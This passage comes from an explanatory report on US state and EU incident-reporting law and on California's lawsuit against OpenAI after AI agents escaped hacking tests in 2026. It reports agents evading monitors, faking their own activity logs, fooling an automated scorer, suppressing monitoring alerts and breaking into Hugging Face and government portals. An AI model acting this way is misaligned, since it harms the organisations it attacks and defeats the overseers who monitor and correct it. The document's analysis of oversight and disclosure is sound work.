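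*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 26 September and based on unnamed sources, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure counts cases in which a model did something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around a safeguard, trying to avoid a monitor or leaving a test environment. It covers both internal tests and the real world, and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. In some of the tests, the company was trying to make the model misbehave. Most cases are not known to have harmed anyone.

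Such a total is easy to reach when a company runs hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, a rate that would produce 15,000 attempts in a million runs. But Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model had to escape to finish the task, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI had found far fewer actual incidents. One person briefed on its review told Reuters in mid-September that the company had found about two dozen cases of agents acting in undesirable ways, though the number was still rising.

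The total therefore indicates how much a developer must sort through to find the few cases that outsiders need to hear about. It does not mean that tens of thousands of organisations are waiting for a notice. Neither company has published a breakdown that separates failed escapes in deliberately difficult tests from break-ins at government agencies.

Altman blamed OpenAI's slowness on this volume of material. He wrote on 25 September that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked", and that OpenAI was trying to balance transparency with understanding "petabytes of agent activity logs" and working with the affected organisations (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*). A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The review covered billions of runs, so OpenAI plausibly needed until August to find one agent's visit to an Australian website in June.

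The explanation works less well for what OpenAI did after it had found something. It knew about the wiki and decided not to disclose it, so the size of the logs was not why the public heard nothing. In the Medicare portal case, it had the relevant records by 12 August. Four more weeks of checking might have been justified if they had produced a reliable account, but the email OpenAI finally sent was still wrong about the credentials.

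## State incident-reporting laws in the United States and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI waited about four weeks before telling Services Australia what it had found, and no American law clearly gave it a deadline. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report some incidents to the state. California's law, SB 53, was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the state office that receives the reports concluded the intrusion did not qualify. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under much older laws.

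### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that Newsom thought SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" because it dealt only with the most advanced models. After the veto, he commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and SB 53 largely followed their advice.

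SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

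1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do this outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

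A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

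The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the text of the section on reports reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report later but does not have to. The section does not require the developer to explain the cause or the remedy, which a cloud provider must do in its final report under NIS2, or to tell the organisation whose systems the model entered.

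California's public-records law does not apply to the reports. The emergency office and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary. Anonymizing it well will be difficult because there are so few frontier developers. Anyone reading about thousands of agents escaping from a hacking test would know which developer was involved, so the office will probably have to write in very general terms.

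Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. But the office has to review only the developers' reports and may ignore the others.

SB 53 also imposes an ongoing duty that is more relevant to OpenAI's test, because the main model involved was never meant for release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large frontier developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, but its published framework must describe how it assesses those risks, which limits this loophole somewhat.

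A large developer that fails to report, or that breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

### How the legislature narrowed the bill in 2025

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to report more incidents. The committee's analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm. The committee did not identify these kinds, but they were presumably the theft of weights and the loss of control, since the final text covers both only when they result in death or bodily injury. A developer whose model is stolen therefore need not tell California unless the theft leads to death or injury.

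The same round of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. It also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential instead of public. The amendments removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, so any change now requires a new statute. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

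The harm condition leaves out the cases in which a report would be most useful, because a state is likely to hear about a death without a reporting law. There is still a reasonable defence of the condition. Death and injury are much easier to recognise than "loss of control", which is vague enough that a developer running hundreds of thousands of tests might have to report every time a model did something its testers had not expected.

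### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill's original reporting trigger was broader than California's and included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this trigger with California's definition. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Institute for Law & AI, 2026).

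The laws differ more in how they treat a qualifying incident. New York's act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The frontier developers operate in every state, so they will probably report to California at the same time, making New York's deadline the effective one for both.

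The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the requirements in New York's and Illinois's laws as stronger than California's. Arnold and Llerena object to some states' restrictions on sharing the assessments of internal use. They give the example of information that an Illinois agency cannot share with federal officials, who may be the people who need it.

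### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualified

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena had reached a more tentative conclusion in July, when they went through the definition one element at a time.

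The first three kinds of incident are easy to rule out. The agents stole credentials, datasets and code, but nobody has reported the theft of a frontier model's weights or any injury. The intrusion resembles the conduct in the definition of a catastrophic risk, because models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The third kind sounds closest to what happened, and OpenAI has since told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but none of those cases would count without a death or injury.

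The fourth kind does not require harm. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements, and a developer has to report only if it finds all three.

**Deception of the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. Wijk and colleagues found that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and Mission Local reported that they faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings came out after Arnold and Llerena wrote their article, and they make the case for deception considerably stronger. However, the agents may merely have used every means available to finish a task, and they did not hide their message board very well, since a team at OpenAI saw it in May. A lawyer could also argue that fooling a scorer is cheating on a test rather than trying to subvert the "controls or monitoring" that the law refers to.

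**Outside a test designed to elicit it.** The intrusion began in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into attacks. Its designers did not ask models to deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off the models' safeguards and told them to hack, and that getting around controls is a predictable result. That reply seems weaker, since it would exempt almost anything a model did during a hacking test.

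Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. The intrusion caused little financial loss, and a break-in at a software company is far from mass casualties. Most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the risk somewhat, so if any increase were enough, the requirement would exclude very little. The best argument that the attack meets the requirement is OpenAI's own description of it as a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The law requires a demonstration of greater risk, not actual harm, and about 700 agents attacking a company together with no human direction is a fairly good demonstration.

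Given the facts available by the end of August, the case that OpenAI had to file a report was stronger than the state's emergency office had acknowledged, but OpenAI could still have defended a decision not to file. Whether it filed is not public. Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that a developer often cannot know whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until someone investigates, and reports are supposed to help start that investigation.

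The definition also requires that the incident involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not usually publish such figures, so outsiders cannot check whether its research prototype was above the threshold. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were below it. If his figures count computing the same way the law does, some of the models in Anthropic's four break-ins may fall outside the reporting duty, however serious the incident. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

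A mandatory report would have added little to what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it matched its evidence with Hugging Face's, the report was due by 4 August. By then the public had known for two weeks that OpenAI's models were responsible, and OpenAI's notice of 21 July contained more than the four items on the state's list. The report would not have had to cover the earlier warning signs. A report on the agents' takeover of an internal service on 5 July could have added more, because OpenAI kept that event almost entirely private. But the argument that the takeover demonstrated a catastrophic risk is even weaker.

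Legislators have little way of judging how well the law is working. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first yearly summary may help, but if it lists no incidents, legislators could not tell from it whether none qualified or developers failed to report them.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

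On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, although Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier.

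OpenAI's proposed wording is an improvement because it drops the need to prove deception or catastrophic risk. The table shows how the wording would apply to some of the year's incidents, assuming that matching conduct would also have to be reported.

| Incident | SB 53 as it stands | OpenAI's proposed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Disputed; the state's emergency office says no | Yes |
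| Agents' takeover of a service inside OpenAI, 5 July | Probably not | No, as the service was OpenAI's own |
| Entry into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Almost certainly not | Probably, though the portal asked for no password |
| Posts on the German developers' wiki | No | Probably not, as anyone could edit it |
| 53 users' images posted online | No | Probably not, as OpenAI held the images |

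The word "could" might also include failed attempts, such as the agents' effort to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. But OpenAI's wording covers only harm to outside organisations, so the company could still have kept the July takeover private, even though it was the clearest warning of what happened at Hugging Face a week later.

OpenAI already knew of the break-in at the Medicare portal when it asked for this change, but it did not tell Services Australia until almost three weeks later.

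Critics suspected a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared makes AI control systems, warning that the extra staff and monitoring would create a regulatory "moat" around established firms. OpenAI had made the same argument to Newsom a year earlier, when it was trying to limit state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". It now reports that its new safeguards have required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

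Kimura's objection is weaker against SB 53 than against a general AI law. A start-up that trains models with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, and one with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of them. The objection would become more serious if California lowered those thresholds, though Kimura conceded that the protections might be necessary even if they also help OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Calvin found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny", since it had not backed the bill until after Newsom signed it.

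The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, and the legislature apparently did not amend SB 53. The National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* counts 22 major privacy and AI bills that Newsom signed by the 30 September deadline, on subjects such as chatbots, workplace surveillance and AI auditing. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These could eventually make a developer's safety claims easier to check, but they do not change the definition of a critical safety incident.

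### Whether the vetoed bill would have covered the intrusion

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in that conclusion.

The text of SB 1047 supports his claim well. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. Such incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's technical or administrative controls, both of which happened in July. The incident did not have to involve deception or an actual injury, but it had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million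 in damage. OpenAI could therefore have made some of the same arguments. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Calvin thinks mandatory audits would have helped prevent such incidents, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that the veto set state AI policy back about two years. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the eight members of Congress who intervened against SB 1047 in 2024, did not regret doing so. Khanna said Congress should regulate the use of reinforcement learning through a national AI safety institute.

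### The September 2026 accord and the missing federal duty

No such institute has that power, and the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of SB 53's reporting section, but Congress has not passed one. CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents that has yet to take effect, would require reports from organisations that suffer an attack, but not from a developer whose model carries one out.

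The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. In late September 2026, executives of the leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Trump had them promise to "self-police", which he considers the best balance between progress and safety. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the result as a nonbinding agreement to develop AI responsibly. A company that signed it would therefore not break the law by concealing an incident.

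The accord might still matter if the companies hold one another to it, and companies can make voluntary promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. But OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier, in its own disclosure framework, to "err on the side of transparency", and it needed outside researchers to find several of its incidents. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require the most powerful developers to submit their models for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

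### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. Both may be right, since Bonta's complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural.

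On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure test environments, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. A business practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to mislead the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. This looks like the stronger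 claim because OpenAI has published the early warning signs and acknowledged the gap in its monitoring of research tests, so the dispute will be about what exactly it had promised.

The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value. This claim is weaker, because the agents disrupted only certain organisations, and the harm to hospitals and power grids that Bonta warns of has not occurred. California courts have ruled both ways on nuisance suits by the state or its counties against an industry. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the liability of paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 a trial judge rejected a similar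 case against opioid manufacturers. If a court follows the lead-paint decision, much will depend on what OpenAI knew when it let the tests continue.

According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered. Bonta's statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a definition of "lost control", the figure could include anything from an unauthorised message board to a break-in at a government agency. It is several times the two dozen or so cases that a person briefed on OpenAI's review mentioned in September, so either the review found many more or OpenAI counted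 them differently for the state.

The complaint and OpenAI's published account differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face told the company about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI credited its own network alert of 19 July and said it had contacted Hugging Face first. The attorney general may be relying on something OpenAI told his office privately or on early press reports.

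The state wants court orders that would stop the alleged violations and make OpenAI test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to return money obtained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The potential penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is therefore much larger than SB 53's penalty for a single missed report, and Bonta does not have to prove that any incident met SB 53's definition.

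OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has found. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, its strengthened safeguards and its framework for disclosing misbehaviour. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their models broke into other organisations' systems, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions, which would be unlawful even if every competitor had done the same.

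No court has ruled on any of these claims. Defendants in California normally have 30 days from receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer may not come before the middle of December. Reuters calls the case the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Florida's attorney general had already cited the attacks, along with ChatGPT's alleged harms to minors, in asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has also sued, partly under California's law against unauthorised computer access.

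### What a lawsuit can bring out

Before the suit, OpenAI chose how to answer the state's questions. According to Bonta, it sent "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The messages were presumably notices to affected organisations, like the one Services Australia received. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

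In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents, question employees under oath and ask the judge to penalise a refusal. It could therefore investigate matters that OpenAI put off limits to Wijk and colleagues, such as how well its safeguards had worked and how good its own investigation was. Bonta's lawyers can ask who saw the message board in May, whom they told, and why the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. A report under SB 53 would include none of this, because the law requires only a short statement about the incident. Employees could be important witnesses. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, and Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward.

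Disclosure through the lawsuit is slow and uncertain. Documents the two sides exchange usually stay private until they are filed in court, and even then a judge can seal trade secrets. OpenAI can also withhold its lawyers' communications, possibly including some of CrowdStrike's work for them. Many such cases settle before trial, and the public may then learn the terms without seeing most of the evidence. Unless a judge orders it, the lawsuit will not bring faster warnings to people whose systems an agent enters in the meantime.

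Lawsuits that use a company's own disclosures as evidence can also discourage companies from disclosing. Bonta built his case partly on what OpenAI had published, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. It would have been harder to build a case against a developer with a similar record that had not blogged about it. But Bonta's claim about misleading statements concerns both OpenAI's promises and the failures it later admitted, so a developer could also protect itself by promising less about its safeguards until it has tested them.

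## Serious-incident reporting under the European Union's AI Act

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their models in the European Union, so they must comply with its AI Act. The Act contains two separate duties to report a "serious incident". Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and took effect in August 2025. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it will cover almost no systems until December 2027. Since the summer of 2026, the European Commission has had to decide whether Article 55 applies to a model that breaks into another company's systems while its developer is still testing the model.

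### What counts as a serious incident

The two articles share one definition. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
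- serious harm to property or the environment.

A computer break-in counts only if it leads to one of the four listed harms. The list is still much broader than the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53, because it sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar losses and it covers fundamental rights, which SB 53 does not. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a model that copies people's personal records might trigger a report even if it hurts nobody.

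### The two duties

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other cases |
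| Start date | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | In effect, 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery |

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so many of the Claude models that Kaplan put below 10^26 operations could still fall under Article 55. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

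Article 73 works more like an ordinary product-safety rule. Suppose an employer finds that its screening software rejects women because of their sex, which breaches EU equality law. The employer must tell the provider, and the provider must report the problem to the authorities within 15 days of either of them learning of it. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the software in a way that could obscure the cause.

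An amendment that took effect in the summer of 2026 determines when providers must start reporting under Article 73. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) calls it the first major amendment to the Act. The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. It did not postpone Article 73 itself, but until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and providers have nothing to report under the article.

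### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not define "undue delay" or list what a report must contain. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, fills both gaps. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

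| Harm that the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

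The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days after the resolution and adds a root-cause analysis, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

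This is far more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires. The final report must also include any patterns connected to the incident that the company found in its monitoring, such as near misses. But the code refers here to monitoring of models already on the market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to include warning signs from its own tests.

The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. On a narrow reading, the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms listed in the definition. On a broad reading, companies that signed the code promised to report serious breaches whether or not such harm follows. The broad reading makes better sense of the deadline, which would rarely apply under the narrow one. But a voluntary code cannot enlarge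 the legal definition, and a company could argue this if the Commission tried to fine it.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act.

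A company that has not signed the code still has to report under Article 55. It must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and the Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company like Meta, which has not signed, has not accepted a deadline in days, so a dispute over a late report would depend on the meaning of "undue delay". *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) lists Meta's models among those involved in the year's hacking incidents, so the lack of a fixed deadline could matter soon.

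### How the rules apply to a break-in during testing

Article 73 would not have applied to the intrusion at Hugging Face even without the postponement, because OpenAI was running a hacking test on general-purpose models, which is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

Article 55 is harder to apply. Nobody has reported a death or an injury, and Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, so they caused no irreversible disruption. The agents did take credentials, datasets and private code, but this may not be serious harm to "property" because the Act does not settle whether property includes data. One of Anthropic's July cases fits the definition better. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which could breach EU data-protection law if the records described people in the EU. Anthropic has not named the organisation, so outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

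Under the broad reading of the code, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it matched its evidence with Hugging Face's. If OpenAI regarded the incident as resolved on 29 July, when it shut down the last related version of the model, its final report was due by 27 September. That report would have had to explain the chain of events and the root cause, so it should have covered the training that rewarded cheating.

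*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) quotes an official who said on 31 July that both companies had privately told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. That means the Commission knew about OpenAI's incident by 21 July, well within a five-day deadline. Anthropic had found its three cases by 24 July and published them on 30 July, one day after a five-day deadline would have passed, so it is unclear whether its private message came in time. It is also unclear whether either company's message was a formal incident report.

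Neither the Act nor the code requires a developer to notify an organisation that its model broke into. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare case to the AI Office within five days of recording it, Services Australia could still have waited until September for its email. But the code would have required the report to identify the victim, so the AI Office could have asked OpenAI whether it had told the agency.

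### Whether the research exemption excludes the break-ins

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks this exemption clearly covers the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service. He said the lawmakers had never envisaged the problem.

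Four members of the European Parliament who want the Act to cover such cases agree with him about its present scope. The four, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, complained in September that it does not apply to research or testing and so leaves Europeans exposed to "dangerous experiments" (Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), an AFP story). Their view deserves some weight because they would gain politically from the opposite reading.

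European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not police tests as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

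The comparison with a laboratory leak explains why people want a rule, but it does not show that the AI Act contains one. A laboratory that lets a virus out is responsible under biosafety and liability law, but the leak does not bring the virus under the rules on selling medicines. The AI Act is likewise mostly a law about products. Its exemption ends when a developer puts a model on the market, and it still applies to a model that does damage before then.

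The Commission has better arguments than this. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the development, sale or use of their models. The Act's preamble also calls for providers to report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". This wording would be odd if nothing that happened in development could count as a serious incident. Scannell's side could reply that a preamble is not binding, and that "development" may mean further work on a model already on sale.

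The exemption covers only testing before release, so each model's release date also matters. If Anthropic was already selling Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial product, in the EU when it ran the test, the exemption should not cover it. The same may be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI's July notice described only the other model as "pre-release". But nearly all the agents ran on the research prototype, which was never meant for sale.

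The Commission told MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, that it would judge each incident separately, and that a developer's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market. That could bring models like OpenAI's prototype under the Act. The Act's preamble gives this reading some support because it exempts purely internal uses only where they do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model. If OpenAI built the prototype from the same initial training run as a product it sells, the Commission could argue that the prototype was already covered. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

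The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion may not apply here. The Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to be in Hugging Face's servers.

The Commission therefore seems to have a good case over models already on sale and a much weaker one over the prototype. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the law updated if the exemption turns out to be as broad as Scannell believes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argues that no update should be needed, because the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" around an agent that has left its controlled environment. His argument rests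 on the law's purpose, which EU courts do take seriously, but they would have to weigh it against a fairly explicit exemption.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In late August, less than a month after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of questions, one about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the other about copyright and training data. On 9 October, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from the Swiss news agency AWP, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

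Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On the same day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, evaluation and monitoring, but she did not name any company.

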